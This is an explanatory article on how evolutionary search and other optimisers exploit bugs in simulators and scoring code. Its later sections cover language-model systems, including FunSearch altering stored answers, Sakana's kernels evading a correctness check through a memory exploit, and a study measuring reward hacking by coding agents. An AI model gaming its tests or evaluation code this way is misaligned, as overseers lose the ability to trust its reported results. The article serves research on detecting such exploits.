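# Unintended debugging: how evolutionary search exposes bugs in simulators and fitness code

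## What is unintended debugging, and how does it differ from a badly chosen goal?

Unintended debugging occurs when an evolutionary algorithm, a search method that breeds candidate solutions according to their scores, exposes an unknown software or hardware bug. In 1997, the software researcher Robert Feldt used such an algorithm to design a braking controller for aircraft landing on a carrier, and its controllers scored almost perfectly because of an arithmetic overflow in the simulator. The name comes from *The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution* (Lehman, Clune and colleagues, 2018), which collects Feldt's story and many like it from the people who ran the experiments.

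An evolutionary algorithm works on a population of candidates, such as robot bodies, circuit layouts or pieces of program text. It scores every candidate, and this score is the experimenter's only way to specify what the search should find. The algorithm then selects the better candidates, copies them, and varies the copies at random, either by changing part of one copy (mutation) or by joining parts of two (crossover). The varied copies form the next generation, and the process repeats.

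Schulte, Forrest and Weimer (2010), in *Automated Program Repair through the Evolution of Assembly Code*, used this loop to repair faulty programs. Each candidate was a variant of the faulty program, represented as a list of machine-level instructions. Mutation deleted an instruction, swapped two, or copied one to another place. A typical program had five tests that it already passed and one that it failed because of the bug. A candidate's score was a weighted sum of the tests it passed, or zero if it would not assemble into a working file. The population held 40 variants, and the search ran for at most ten generations.

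The fitness function is the code that scores each candidate; here it added up test results. Many experiments also need a simulator, a program that stands in for the physical world or a game, because building and breaking thousands of walking robots is impractical. The harness is the surrounding software that runs candidates, enforces limits and records scores. Schulte and colleagues' harness stopped any test after eight seconds and ran everything inside a virtual machine, a software imitation of a separate computer, because a randomly altered program might do almost anything to the machine running it.

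### The 2018 collection

Researchers had traded stories of misbehaving evolution for years, in laboratories and as comic relief in talks, but had seldom printed them. Lehman and colleagues sent a call for anecdotes to the field's mailing lists, received 90 submissions, and chose 32 anecdotes representing the work of more than 50 researchers. Everyone behind a chosen submission became a co-author. The journal *Artificial Life* published the final version in 2020, in which Lehman and colleagues give the same counts. They sort the anecdotes, roughly by their own account, into four categories:

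- **Misspecified fitness functions:** the search shows that what the experimenter asked for differs from what the experimenter thought they were asking for.
- **Unintended debugging:** the search reveals and exploits software or hardware bugs that nobody knew about.
- **Exceeded experimenter expectations:** the search finds a legitimate solution beyond what the experimenter thought it would produce.
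- **Convergence with biology:** the search arrives at something that also occurs in nature, despite the difference in medium.

Unintended debugging happens when an evolutionary search exposes a fault that the experimenter wasn't looking for. A physics simulator only approximates the world, and its developers test it on the motions they expect. Outside that range, it may contain an error too small or too rare for anyone to have noticed. If a candidate happens to gain from the error, it scores well, the algorithm copies it, and later generations gain more. The experimenter wanted a swimming creature or a brake controller, but the result reveals a bug instead. Lehman and colleagues count this as a benefit, since the fault would otherwise have stayed in the simulator. The search usually exposes a fault by exploiting it, but not always. In one of their cases, a fault had disabled a simulated robot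 arm's main motor, and the researchers noticed because the search took five times as long as before and then solved the task anyway.

The collection is good evidence that such things happen, but poor evidence of how often. The accounts come from the people who ran the experiments, span more than two decades of largely unrelated work, and were fact-checked, according to Lehman and colleagues. However, the organisers picked the anecdotes for surprise from responses to a call for surprising stories, and nobody recorded how many experiments ran without incident in the same years. The collection therefore can't be used to calculate a rate or to compare evolutionary search with other methods. Lehman and colleagues conclude that the abundance of examples suggests surprise is common in the field, but 32 anecdotes selected this way don't support that conclusion.

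There is also a bias in the other direction. These episodes are under-reported in journals because researchers usually fix the bug, rerun the experiment and publish only the final version. Lehman and colleagues make this point and propose surveying practitioners about how often they are surprised, though they note that a survey would also rely on self-report. They also warn of hindsight bias, since an exploit looks obvious once someone has explained it, and readers then underrate how unexpected it was.

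### Two earlier statements of the idea

Karl Sims described the idea in 1994, before it had this name. Sims, whose block-built virtual creatures of that year remain among the field's best-known products, wrote that evolving creatures would inevitably find and exploit any bug that broke the conservation of energy, or even a rounding error. He called this "a lazy and often amusing approach" to debugging, though not necessarily the most practical one.

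Five years later the word appeared in the title of a paper by Mansanne, Carrère and colleagues (1999), *Evolutionary Algorithms as Fitness Function Debuggers*. They repeat a saying common among practitioners, that if a fitness function has a bug, the evolutionary algorithm will find it. Their example came from oil prospecting, where geophysicists set off an explosion near the surface, record the echoes, and try to infer how fast sound travels through each part of the ground below.

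In *Using Domain Knowledge in Evolutionary System Identification*, Schoenauer and Sebag describe how the team scored each candidate map of the underground by Semblance, a measure of how well the echoes line up horizontally once a computer has processed them with that map. If the map is right, they should line up. The experts thought Semblance more robust than the obvious alternative, a full simulation of the sound waves, and it took about a tenth of the computation. The team tested the search on an artificial underground whose layout they knew. The search returned maps that scored better than the true one but that a beginning geophysics student would have rejected, such as one with a slow layer between two very fast ones.

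Nothing in Schoenauer and Sebag's account suggests that the Semblance code malfunctioned. The true map did not have the highest Semblance. The criterion had worked for geologists because they also applied common sense, which the algorithm lacked. The team eliminated the absurd maps by alternating the two scores, using Semblance for five to ten generations and then the wave simulation for two to five.

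"Bug" had two meanings before Lehman and colleagues took up the subject. Sims wrote about a simulator that computes its physics wrongly, while Mansanne and colleagues wrote about a score that rewards the wrong thing. Lehman and colleagues retell the seismic story from Mansanne and colleagues and classify it as a case of a misspecified fitness function.

### A flaw in the goal, or in the code that tests it

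A misspecified fitness function works as written but does not measure what the experimenter wanted. In unintended debugging, the goal may be sound, but the software or hardware that tests candidates against it is faulty. A rough way to tell them apart is to imagine showing the behaviour to whoever wrote the component. If they would say the component is supposed to do that, the goal was wrong, but if they would say it should never happen, the search has found a bug. The distinction matters in practice because correcting a simulator helps everyone who uses it, whereas a better fitness function may help only the one experiment.

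Both kinds of exploit are forms of specification gaming, which means satisfying the literal specification of a task without achieving the intended result. Researchers in reinforcement learning, which trains an agent by trial and error to collect more of a numerical reward, also call it reward hacking. Dharna, Lu and colleagues (2026) make a similar division in *AI Finds A Way*, which is a sequel to the 2018 collection and covers machine learning more widely. Either the reward is flawed and researchers must change it, or the environment is flawed and they must fix a bug or enforce a constraint they had left implicit. Dharna and colleagues call the boundary fuzzy, since reward and environment together specify the task.

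Under this scheme, most unintended debugging is specification gaming through the environment, with the added condition that nobody knew about the fault. Lehman and colleagues had linked reward hacking only to cases of misspecified fitness functions.

### Three hard cases

GenProg, an evolutionary program-repair system that Westley Weimer, Stephanie Forrest and others introduced in 2009, varies a faulty program until some variant passes every test. Weimer (2013) described some of its failures in a conference lecture, *Advances in Automated Program Repair and a Call to Arms*. Several were plainly caused by flaws in the goal. A small web server had a security hole in its handling of POST requests, which browsers use to send data to a server. The five tests of normal behaviour covered such things as fetching the home page but did not check POST, and GenProg closed the hole by removing POST altogether.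 Adding another test produced a proper repair. When MIT's Lincoln Laboratory tried GenProg on a faulty sorting program, the tests checked only that the output was in order, so the "repaired" program passed by always returning an empty list.

Another case was just as clearly a bug. When a Unix program ends, the operating system passes a number to whatever launched it, and different bits of that number record different kinds of ending. The test harness of the programming language PHP and GenProg's own wrapper interpreted those bits differently, so a crash counted as a pass. As a result, GenProg produced a program that always crashed. Weimer asked the audience who would be at fault if this happened at a company that had deployed the system.

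The deleted files are harder to place. Here the fitness function compared each program's output with the correct output, which the researchers had stored in text files. After several generations, Lehman and colleagues relate, many candidates suddenly had perfect scores, although inspection showed that they were still broken. One candidate had deleted the stored files when it ran. With the files gone, the test code gave full marks to that candidate and to all its peers. (In Weimer's shorter telling, the winning program deletes the trusted output and then outputs nothing.)

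Lehman and colleagues class this as a misspecified fitness function, and the error was in the fitness code. But the goal, to reproduce the stored output, was reasonable. Nobody meant a missing file to count as a match or a candidate to be able to remove the answers, so by Lehman and colleagues' own definition this looks like unintended debugging. Weimer's lecture groups the cases better, placing the empty sort under the quality of the tests and the deleted file under the test framework. The story also shows how such episodes drop out of the formal record. Lehman and colleagues cite a paper by Schulte and colleagues for it, but that paper describes the tests and the virtual machine without mentioning the deletion.

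The computer scientist William Punch was working with physicists who wanted new low-energy arrangements of carbon, like the buckyball, a hollow cage of carbon atoms. The physicists supplied a well-vetted model of the forces between the atoms. It served as both simulator and fitness function, since the energy it computed was the score. The search achieved very low energies by putting all the atoms at the same point in space. The physicists asked why the algorithm had violated the laws of physics, and Punch's team asked why the model didn't rule that case out. The physicists patched the model. The search then found another arrangement with a very good score that broke a different physical law, and the physicists ended the collaboration.

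Lehman and colleagues count this as misspecified fitness too, because fitness functions often leave out what experts know but don't state. That describes the seismic case well and the carbon case less well. The physicists did want the arrangement with the lowest energy, but their model computed that energy wrongly for an arrangement they had not considered. Lehman and colleagues describe the second failure as "another edge case in the simulator". One could answer that the model was never meant for atoms lying on top of one another, so it had a gap rather than an error. Whether that is right depends on what its developers understood it to cover, which is seldom documented for research code.

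**The StarCraft II handover.** This example comes from reinforcement learning, not evolutionary search, so it is unintended debugging only by extension. The StarCraft Multi-Agent Challenge is a test-bed in which learning agents each control one unit in small battles in the video game StarCraft II. Jakob Foerster, who worked on it, told Dharna and colleagues that rewards rose in the first experiments and the team took this for progress. When the researchers watched the battles, they saw that the agents had only learned to run out of the area in which the simulator gave them control. Outside that area, the game's built-in AI, a conventional program that Foerster calls "pretty competent", took back control and did the fighting.

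Dharna and colleagues list the case among flaws in the environment because the researchers changed the boundary logic so that the built-in AI could no longer intervene. They write that they would have listed the same behaviour as an exploit of the reward if the researchers had instead penalised the agents whenever the built-in AI took over.

That is a reason not to classify exploits by how they were fixed. Until somebody chose a fix, the agents, the reward and the software would have been the same either way. A label that depends on the fix therefore cannot explain why the exploit occurred, and a count of such labels would partly measure which repairs researchers find convenient. Exploits can be classified before any fix by asking what the programmers intended, although this gives two answers for the handover. The built-in AI was doing what StarCraft II's programmers built it to do, but the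 researchers who connected the agents to the game had presumably never meant a unit to escape its agent's control by walking away.

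## Which bugs did evolved programs find, and how did the exploits work?

Lehman and colleagues describe ten cases of unintended debugging, counting two bugs in one Atari game separately. Four involve errors in simulated physics, two involve arithmetic or memory, and two involve the Atari game's logic. In the remaining two, part of a robot arm did not work and the search solved the task without it.

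### Simulated physics

A physics simulator calculates the forces at one instant, treats them as constant for a short time step, moves every body accordingly, and repeats. The simplest way to do this is the explicit Euler method, which calculates each body's new position and velocity entirely from the old ones. The simulator for Karl Sims's virtual creatures used this method at first. The method worked for ordinary movement, but errors built up when bodies moved fast.

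Sims scored swimming creatures by their speed through simulated water. Lehman and colleagues report that some creatures twitched small body parts rapidly and travelled at unrealistic speeds, with the extra energy coming from accumulated errors in the simulation.

A weight on a spring shows how this can happen. (The example is an illustration, not Sims's code.) Let the weight have mass 1, position x and velocity v, and let the spring pull it back with a force of w²x, so that it swings with frequency w, measured in radians per second. Without friction, a real weight would keep the same energy forever. One Euler step of length h gives:

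new x = x + hv

new v = v − hw²x

The energy is ½(v² + w²x²). If we put the new values into this formula and multiply out, the terms containing x times v cancel, which leaves:

new energy = (1 + (hw)²) × old energy

So the weight gains energy at every step, wherever it is in its swing. With a step of 0.01 seconds, a slow weight with w = 1 gains about 1% in one second, while a faster one with w = 10 ends up with about 2.7 times its original energy. After ten seconds, roughly the length of one of Sims's tests, the slow weight has gained about 10% and the fast one has multiplied its energy by about 21,000. Water resistance would have drained much of this energy from a simulated swimmer, but an algorithm that selects for speed will still favour rapid twitching, because the error grows with the square of the frequency.

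It also makes sense that the twitching parts were small. Sims made muscle strength proportional to a body part's cross-section, while mass grew with volume, as in animals, so small parts were strong for their weight.

A shorter time step reduces the error but requires more computation. In the example, halving the step to 0.005 seconds cuts the fast weight's growth over one second from a factor of 2.7 to about 1.65, but doubles the number of steps. The simulator in Sims's published work used a more accurate method, Runge–Kutta–Fehlberg, which estimates its own error and adjusts the time step accordingly. Switching to this method was presumably the fix, although Lehman and colleagues write only that patches removed the exploits.

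The jumping creatures, which Sims scored by how high they lifted the lowest part of their body, exploited a different fault. When a creature knocked the corners of two of its own parts together in a certain way, an error in the collision code threw it into the air. A better integration method alone would probably not have fixed this, since the energy came from the response to a single collision. On the page *Evolved Virtual Creatures* (1994), Sims points visitors to "bloopers" that show unexpected methods of cheating. After the patches, the search produced many ways of moving that obeyed the simulated physics.

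Nick Cheney and colleagues later evolved the bodies of soft robots, built from cells, to move across the ground. To save computation, their simulator chose a separate time step for each robot. It gave robots with fewer cells longer steps because it treated them as more stable. The search produced robots with only a few cells. In one long step, their lowest cells could pass into the ground before the simulator checked for a collision. The simulator then pushed the cells out, and the energy from these pushes made the robots vibrate and drift quickly along the ground.

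Many physics engines push overlapping objects apart with a spring-like force proportional to the depth of the overlap. If Cheney's engine worked this way, a cell falling at speed v could sink into the ground by as much as v times the time step h before the next check, without meeting any resistance. The spring force would then give the cell extra energy proportional to the square of the depth, so doubling the time step could quadruple that energy.

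This case differs from the others because each robot's body determined how accurately the simulator tested it. A mutation that removed cells made the physics less accurate and raised the score, and the robot's descendants inherited both effects. Cheney's team increased the damping on contact with the ground, raised the minimum size of a robot, and adjusted the calculation of the time step. Only the last change addresses the cause. Damping removes the energy after it has appeared, and a size limit only excludes the robots with the largest error.

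The fourth physics example comes from NeuroEvolving Robotic Operatives (NERO), a video game released in 2005. Players train robots that evolve as the game runs, and the game encourages players to put up walls so that the robots learn to go round obstacles. During development, the robots repeatedly evolved a wiggle that carried them up the walls and over the top. Lehman and colleagues trace this to a little-known bug in Torque, the game's commercial engine, but do not explain the bug. After the developers closed the loophole, the robots evolved to walk round the walls.

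*Recent Developments in the Evolution of Morphologies and Controllers* (Taylor and Massey, 2001) describes rebuilding Sims's system on ordinary PCs with a commercial physics engine from MathEngine. A typical run bred 300 creatures for 50 to 100 generations, with a time step of 0.05 seconds. Although Taylor and Massey tried to limit the forces at the joints, some creatures evolved movements too violent for the engine to calculate at that step size. Numerical errors accumulated until the engine could no longer find velocities that kept the body parts joined, and the parts flew off in random directions.

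Taylor and Massey detected the failures without changing the engine. The engine issued warnings when a calculation was close to breaking down, so they counted the warnings for each creature and stopped the test once the count passed a threshold. They also stopped the test if a creature reached an impossibly high velocity, a sign that it had already exploded.

They do not report that exploding creatures scored well, so this is better evidence that evolution reaches an engine's weak spots than that doing so raises scores. In the same runs, some creatures did score well by starting folded up and then unfolding in one direction, which shifted their centre of mass and counted as distance travelled. The flaw there was in the score, since the engine calculated the movement correctly.

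Taylor and Massey also tried other engines, including Havok, and found that all of them became unstable in some situations. They concluded that an evolutionary algorithm will "almost inevitably" run into such weaknesses. Both worked for MathEngine when they did the research, which makes their criticism of its product more credible but also makes it somewhat harder to trust their remark that the next version was much more stable.

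### Numbers and memory

Robert Feldt's aircraft brake depended on an arithmetic error. In *Generating diverse software versions with genetic programming* (Feldt, 1998), an aircraft hooks a cable attached to tape on two drums, and an evolved program decides every 10 metres how hard to brake the drums. The program must stop aircraft of 4,000 to 25,000 kilograms, arriving at 30 to 100 metres per second, within 335 metres. It must do this without putting more than 360 kilonewtons on the cable or 2.8 g on the pilot, and without exceeding the aircraft's structural limit. The simulator, which other researchers in the department had already used, calculated the forces every 62.5 milliseconds. Programs received penalties for breaking the limits, so a perfect program scored zero.

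The requirements to brake gently and to avoid overrunning conflict. Feldt (1999), in *Genetic Programming as an Explorative Tool in Early Software Development Phases*, examined 400 evolved controllers and found that some braked more gently but overran, while others avoided overrunning but braked harder.

Lehman and colleagues report that the 1997 runs produced nearly perfect brakes almost at once, even for heavy bombers. Feldt found no bug in the evolutionary algorithm, then checked the simulator. The programs were braking with such enormous force that, when the aircraft's hook caught the cable, the simulator's force calculation produced a number too large to store. The force sometimes came out as zero, so the simulator recorded no stress on the aircraft, the cable or the pilot.

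It isn't clear exactly how this happened. Lehman and colleagues call it a floating-point overflow and explain that numbers too large for memory roll over to zero. But under the standard rules for floating-point numbers, the usual format for fractions and very large values, a result that is too large becomes a special value meaning infinity. An infinite force would have exceeded every limit.

Whole numbers do roll over. In 32-bit arithmetic, 65,536 times 65,536 gives exactly zero, because the true answer needs a 33rd binary digit. The simulator may therefore have stored the force as a whole number at some point. Alternatively, an infinity may have turned into the special value "not a number", which results from operations such as subtracting infinity from infinity. That value never tests as greater than a limit, so the program would have escaped the penalty. Feldt's 1998 paper doesn't mention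 the overflow, so it can't settle the matter. It does mention that the simulator had moved from the programming language C to Java, but not whether the 1997 runs came before or after.

It is also unclear how the program avoided a penalty for overrunning. If the braking force had been zero throughout, the aircraft would not have stopped, and the program would have been penalized heavily under the scoring rules in the 1998 paper. Perhaps the overflow affected only the recorded stress, while a separate calculation slowed the aircraft, or perhaps the force was zero for only some of the steps. The scoring rules used in 1997 may also have differed from the published ones.

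The published results appear to come from a repaired simulator. The best of the 80 programs in Feldt's 1998 experiment still failed 392 of 10,000 tests, and the worst failed 3,609. The task had seemed almost trivial, but Feldt's thesis, *Biomimetic Software Engineering Techniques for Dependability* (2002), describes it as too hard for the evolutionary algorithm. The 1998 paper warns that the evaluation environment must be free of errors because it is a "single point of failure". That warning may stem from what had happened the year before. Feldt later applied evolution to software testing.

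Also in 1997, Risto Miikkulainen's graduate class in artificial intelligence at the University of Texas at Austin ended with a tournament of five-in-a-row, a larger version of noughts and crosses, on an unlimited board. Most students wrote conventional programs that searched through possible moves. One entry was an evolved neural network that took the board as input and produced the coordinates of its next move. Its output units used an exponential function to cover a wide range of coordinates, which had the side effect of letting the network choose squares extremely far away. Networks that made such distant moves at the start of a game often won.

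The fault was in the opponents' programs, which enlarged their stored copy of the board to include the distant square. Storing every square between the centre and a move one million squares up and one million across takes a trillion entries. At one byte each, that is a terabyte, far more memory than any student's computer had in 1997. The programs ran out of memory, crashed and forfeited the game.

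The distant moves seem to be legal on an infinite board, although Lehman and colleagues call them "nonexistent moves". If they are legal, the network broke no rule and the tournament's scoring worked properly. The bug was a poor choice of data structure in the rival programs. A list of occupied squares would have needed only a few more bytes to store the distant move.

### Two bugs in Q*bert

In the Atari game Q\*bert, the player hops around a pyramid of cubes while avoiding enemies. Patryk Chrabaszcz, Ilya Loshchilov and Frank Hutter tested an evolution strategy, a decades-old method, on Q\*bert and other Atari games in *Back to Basics* (2018). Each candidate was a neural network that chose moves from the pixels on the screen, and its fitness was the game's score.

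Some networks exploited a known bug. The player lured an enemy into jumping off the pyramid with it instead of finishing the first level. The game awarded points for the enemy's death but did not deduct a life for the player's, so the network could repeat the jump until the game ended at the experiment's limit of 100,000 frames.

Another solution relied on a previously unreported bug. The player completed the first level with a particular sequence of moves, and the game then failed to advance to the second. The platforms blinked, and the score rose quickly while the player moved about, apparently aimlessly. The designers had never expected such high scores, so the on-screen counter reset to zero each time it passed 99,999. Lehman and colleagues report a previous record of around 24,000 points for a learning program and a new one of nearly a million, which means the counter must have reset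 about nine times.

*Back to Basics* reports that the network that set this record scored low in 22 of 30 evaluation runs, although only the starting conditions differed between them. The exploit needed an exact sequence of moves, which the network could not always produce. The method also did not find a bug in every game Chrabaszcz and colleagues tried. In the racing game Enduro, most runs converged on a mediocre strategy of keeping the car in the middle of the road, where it sometimes bounced off the car in front.

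The cause of the blinking platforms was still unknown when Lehman and colleagues published the final version of their collection in 2020. The original developers of Q\*bert had not known of the bug, but this is weak evidence that it was well hidden, because they had worked on a different version of the game. The bug may have been present only in the Atari adaptation, which other people had programmed.

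### Robot arms with disabled parts

In an experiment by Carlos Maestre, Stephane Doncieux and others, a robot arm had to move a small box to as many different places as possible. They used MAP-Elites, an evolutionary algorithm that keeps the best candidate for each of many kinds of behaviour. With a working gripper, the arm could grasp the box and even throw it into a basket.

In a follow-up, the researchers disabled the gripper so that it could not open or close. They expected the arm would only be able to push the box, but the search found a way to grasp it. The arm pushed the box towards its base, drew its gripper in close, and then swept the gripper quickly across the table. The collision forced the fingers apart and wedged the box between them, and the arm could then carry it to a wide range of positions.

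David Moriarty and Miikkulainen simulated the other arm, OSCAR-6, in a simulator they had recently modified for work they published in 1996. They were evolving neural networks to bring the arm to a target in mid-air, but their changes had accidentally disabled its main motor, which normally turned the whole arm towards distant targets. The evolved networks bent the elbow slowly away from the target and then whipped it back, and the inertia of the swing turned the entire robot a little. They repeated this movement until the arm reached the target. Since the arm succeeded, the only sign of the fault was the slow search, and a team that investigated only suspiciously good scores would have missed it.

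In both arm experiments, the fault made the task harder and the search found a way around it, whereas Sims's swimmers benefited from a bug. The researchers in the gripper experiment knew about the fault because they had introduced it themselves, but they had overlooked that a blow from outside could still open the fingers. Neither case really fits a category meant for unknown bugs that the search exploits, and neither does the Q\*bert jump, which used a known bug. Excluding these three leaves seven of the ten cases, or six if somebody's prior knowledge of the Torque bug also rules out NERO.

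## Why does search find these bugs, and do newer AI systems find them too?

Evolutionary search finds bugs because it tries many behaviours that no tester would think of and copies whatever scores well, whether or not it is what the experimenter wanted. Other kinds of AI system also learn by trying things and keeping what scores well, and several have exploited bugs too.

### Trying and copying

Random variation produces some robots that move in ways a tester wouldn't check, such as vibrating or banging two of their own corners together, and the simulator has to calculate a result for each of them.

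Suppose that one random candidate in a million triggers a particular bug. The chance that at least one of n candidates triggers it is:

1 − (1 − 0.000001)ⁿ

For 100,000 candidates, this is about 9.5%, and for ten million it is above 99.99%. Taylor and Massey's typical run tested at most 30,000 creatures, so its chance of finding such a bug would have been at most 3%. A hundred runs of that size would together have had a 95% chance.

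The formula treats candidates as independent draws, but real candidates descend from earlier winners, which makes some bugs easier to find. Sims's swimmers gained a little energy by twitching a little faster, so selection could lead them to the exploit step by step. Selection probably couldn't lead programs to Feldt's overflow this way, because braking harder would have made the score worse until the force became too large to store. A program would have had to reach such a force in one jump.

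Once a candidate has found an exploit, copying spreads it quickly. In a two-way tournament, the algorithm draws two candidates at random, copies the one with the higher score, and repeats this until the next generation is full. Let one candidate in a population of 200 have an exploit that beats every other score. A tournament produces a copy without the exploit only if both of the candidates drawn lack it. If a share q of the population lacks the exploit, the expected share in the next generation is therefore q². The share starts at 0.995, and ten squarings give:

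0.995¹⁰²⁴ ≈ 0.006

So about 99% of the population has the exploit after ten generations. It reaches only 15% after five, but 72% after eight.

This ignores chance and mutation. With 200 tournaments per generation, the first candidate with the exploit has a 13% chance of entering none of them and disappearing, unless the algorithm always keeps its best candidate. Mutation also breaks the exploit in some copies. But a candidate with the exploit leaves about two copies per generation at first, so the exploit still tends to spread if it works in more than half of them.

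An exploit is often easier to reach than the real solution. The StarCraft II agents only had to walk out of an area, whereas winning the battles would have taken coordination. If random variation produces an exploit once in a million candidates and a real solution once in a hundred million, the exploit will come first about 99% of the time. A real solution that appears later has to outscore a population full of exploits. Some exploits are hard to reach, though. The record score in Q\*bert depended on an exact sequence of moves.

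The score alone doesn't show whether evolution is exploiting a bug. In *EC surprising us again*, a University of Tsukuba blog post of 4 March 2026, a supervisor describes a student who evolved virtual soft robots with a standard genetic algorithm, a common type of evolutionary algorithm. The student sent a graph of the best score in each generation, which rose and then levelled off, as it would in a healthy run. The supervisor knew the task was tricky and asked for a video, which showed the best robot flying away by exploiting a bug in the physics simulation. The post doesn't identify the bug, but the case shows that ordinary evolutionary methods still exploit simulator bugs in 2026, more than thirty years after Sims's creatures.

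### Learning agents and a learned simulator

The argument doesn't depend on mutation or crossover, so it also applies to reinforcement learning, which has no population of competing copies but still tries many behaviours and makes the rewarded ones more likely. Dharna and colleagues collected 26 anecdotes from across machine learning, representing more than 100 researchers. Sixteen of the anecdotes are new first-hand accounts. Like the 2018 collection, theirs can't show how often exploits occur.

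In one of the older cases, published by Bowen Baker and colleagues in 2020, two teams of reinforcement learning agents played hide-and-seek in a simulated playground with movable blocks, ramps and walls. The playground had no edges at first, and the hiders, who had a head start, learned to grab a wall and run away behind it forever. The researchers then added boundaries and a penalty for leaving the area.

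The agents then developed the kind of strategies the researchers had hoped for. The hiders blocked doorways with boxes, and the seekers used ramps to get over the walls. But later the seekers learned to climb onto a box from a ramp and "surf" the box to the hiders' shelter. This worked because the simulation let agents push themselves along even when they weren't on the ground. The hiders learned to push ramps into a corner at the right angle, so that the ramps passed through the wall and the seekers could no longer use them.

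The agents made ramps disappear by exploiting the way the physics engine, MuJoCo, handled contact between objects. Box surfing is harder to classify because the force on the agents worked as programmed, but presumably nobody had considered what it would do to an agent standing on a box.

David Ha and Jürgen Schmidhuber reported a different kind of exploit in 2018. They trained neural networks to imitate the video game Doom. One network compressed each frame, and another predicted what would happen next. A small controller then learned to play entirely inside this imitation. In some early runs, it learned to move so that the monsters never shot a fireball. Even when a fireball began to form, the controller's movements made it disappear. This worked only because of errors in the predictions, and would have failed in the real game.

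This case is weak evidence that the problem extends beyond evolution, because Ha and Schmidhuber trained the controller with CMA-ES, which is an evolutionary method. It does show the problem in a new kind of simulator, a neural network whose predictions were unreliable in situations unlike its training data. The search led the controller into those situations, and there was no faulty line of code to correct.

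### Language models that write the candidates

In language-model-driven evolution, a language model produces the mutations. FunSearch, which Google DeepMind presented in 2023, prompts a model to write and vary short programs, runs each program, and feeds the better ones back to the model. It found new solutions to the cap set problem, which is to find the largest number of points one can choose in a high-dimensional grid without any three lying on a line.

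Alex Novikov, who worked on FunSearch, told Dharna and colleagues that the team saw attempts to exploit the scoring code over time. Some programs changed their own inputs or shared variables. Others returned a type of number that the scoring code wasn't written for, or answers that triggered edge cases. FunSearch also located the correct answer in the computer's memory and altered it to make it easier to match. GenProg's candidate had similarly deleted the files of correct output.

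Novikov suspects, without counts to support it, that evolving programs is more prone to such exploits than evolving more restricted objects. There is good reason to believe this, because an evolved robot can affect the scoring code only through its movements, while an evolved program may run on the same machine as that code and share its memory.

In February 2025, the Japanese company Sakana AI published results from a similar system and then had to correct them. *The AI CUDA Engineer* (Lange, Prasad and colleagues, 2025) describes a system that writes CUDA kernels, small programs that run calculations on Nvidia's graphics processors. Language models first translate an operation from PyTorch, a machine-learning library, into a working kernel. The system then shows the models up to five correct kernels, ordered from slowest to fastest, and requests four new ones. The harness compares each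 new kernel's output with PyTorch's and measures its speed. The output check is crucial because a kernel that skips the calculation will be faster than any kernel that performs it.

Lange and colleagues reported that the system matched or beat PyTorch on 186 of 250 tasks, with a median speedup of 1.52 times on those tasks and speedups of more than 50 times on a few operations. Sakana announced speedups of 10 to 100 times. Halfacree (2025) reported in *Sakana AI Claims Its "AI CUDA Engineer" Can Deliver 10-100× Performance Gains* that the company had already thrown out some early results because the system had reused output from an earlier PyTorch run.

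Clark reports in *Import AI 401* that after Sakana released its kernels publicly, a Twitter user examined some of them and found that they were evading the test. Within days, Sakana issued a statement, which Halfacree quotes, conceding that the system had found "a memory exploit in the evaluation code" that let some kernels avoid the correctness check, and that it could find other exploits too. The company apologised and said it had made the harness more robust. Its later paper, *Towards Robust Agentic CUDA Kernel Benchmarking, Verification, and Optimization*, reports that existing kernel benchmarks contain exploitable loopholes.

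Sakana CEO David Ha put the real gain from the company's AI CUDA Engineer "closer to the 10% to 100% level", according to a Nikkei Asia report summarised by the headline aggregator Techmeme in *Sakana CEO David Ha says its AI CUDA Engineer "cheated"*. If Ha meant 10% to 100% faster, the published median of 1.52 times was already within that range, and the correction mostly affected the largest claimed speedups. We would expect this if those speedups came from exploits, since skipping work can save far more time than doing it efficiently.

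### How often coding agents do it

In a 2026 workshop paper, *Reward Hacking in Self-Improving Code Agents*, Zhao, Srikanth and colleagues tried to measure how often coding agents reward hack. They gave agents one test to optimise against and kept another, more realistic test hidden. They counted a result as reward hacking if it improved performance on the visible test but not on the hidden one.

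An appendix to *SpecBench* (Zhao, Srikanth and colleagues, 2026) reprints the full text, which describes two sets of tasks. In 43 tasks from KernelBench, the agent had to speed up a kernel. The visible test timed the kernel by itself, and the hidden test timed the training of a whole neural network that used it. In ten tasks from ALE-Bench, the agent wrote programs for problems such as scheduling and packing. The visible test used a few instances of each problem, and the hidden test used the full set.

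The agents ran on Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5.1-Codex and Claude Opus 4.5, which were leading models in late 2025. Each run lasted 100 steps, and the researchers ran every combination three times. They used five configurations, four of which sometimes had the model review its own search for signs of exploitation. Across all of them, 73.8% of the KernelBench results and 46.8% of the ALE-Bench results counted as reward hacking. In the configuration without self-review, the rates were:

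| Model | KernelBench | ALE-Bench |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 81.0% | 43.3% |
| GPT-5.1-Codex | 70.5% | 55.7% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 84.0% | 33.3% |

These are not rates of bug exploitation. On ALE-Bench, as the paper acknowledges, the measure amounts to overfitting, in which a program improves on the few visible instances but not on the rest. On KernelBench, some agents did use tricks, such as disabling the calculations that a network needs in order to learn. But a real improvement could also count as hacking. If an operation takes 2% of the training time, doubling its speed shortens training by only 1%, which random timing variation could easily hide. The paper doesn't separate these cases, so the rate of bug exploitation could be much lower than 73.8%.

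### Do stronger optimisers find more bugs?

Dharna and colleagues argue that more capable optimisers will find exploits that weaker ones missed. Their best example comes from NetHack, a 1987 dungeon game. Martin Klissarov and colleagues (2024) trained an agent to play it by rewarding whatever a language model judged to be progress. One task was to find a character called the Oracle, who lives several levels down. Earlier methods often failed, but the new agent succeeded 40% of the time.

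The agent did so without leaving the first level. It killed and ate a monster called a yellow mould, which made its character hallucinate. In NetHack, a hallucinating player sees every monster as a random other monster, and these appearances change each turn. Often, a monster next to the agent eventually looked like the Oracle. The reward code only checked what was on the screen, so it recorded a success.

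None of the earlier algorithms tested on this task had found the loophole. Klissarov and colleagues speculated that their agent came across rarer features of the game because it explored more deeply. That is plausible, but one case doesn't establish a trend, and nobody knows whether an older method would have found the yellow mould in a longer run.

"Stronger" can mean a longer search, which is more likely to find a rare bug because it tries more candidates. The code-agent study is consistent with this. On KernelBench, the gap between the share of tasks with a visible gain and the share with a hidden gain grew from 26.4 percentage points after 10 steps to 57.8 after 100. However, overfitting and ineffective speedups could also widen the gap.

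"Stronger" can also mean better at the task itself, and there the evidence is mixed. Zhao and colleagues built SpecBench from 30 large programming tasks, such as writing a database or an operating system. The agent sees tests of individual features, and hidden tests combine those features. Almost every agent did well on the visible tests. Models with higher scores on MMLU, a general test of knowledge, lost fewer points on the hidden tests, though even the best models lost some. Longer searches did not reliably narrow the gap between visible and hidden scores, and in several settings the largest gaps grew.

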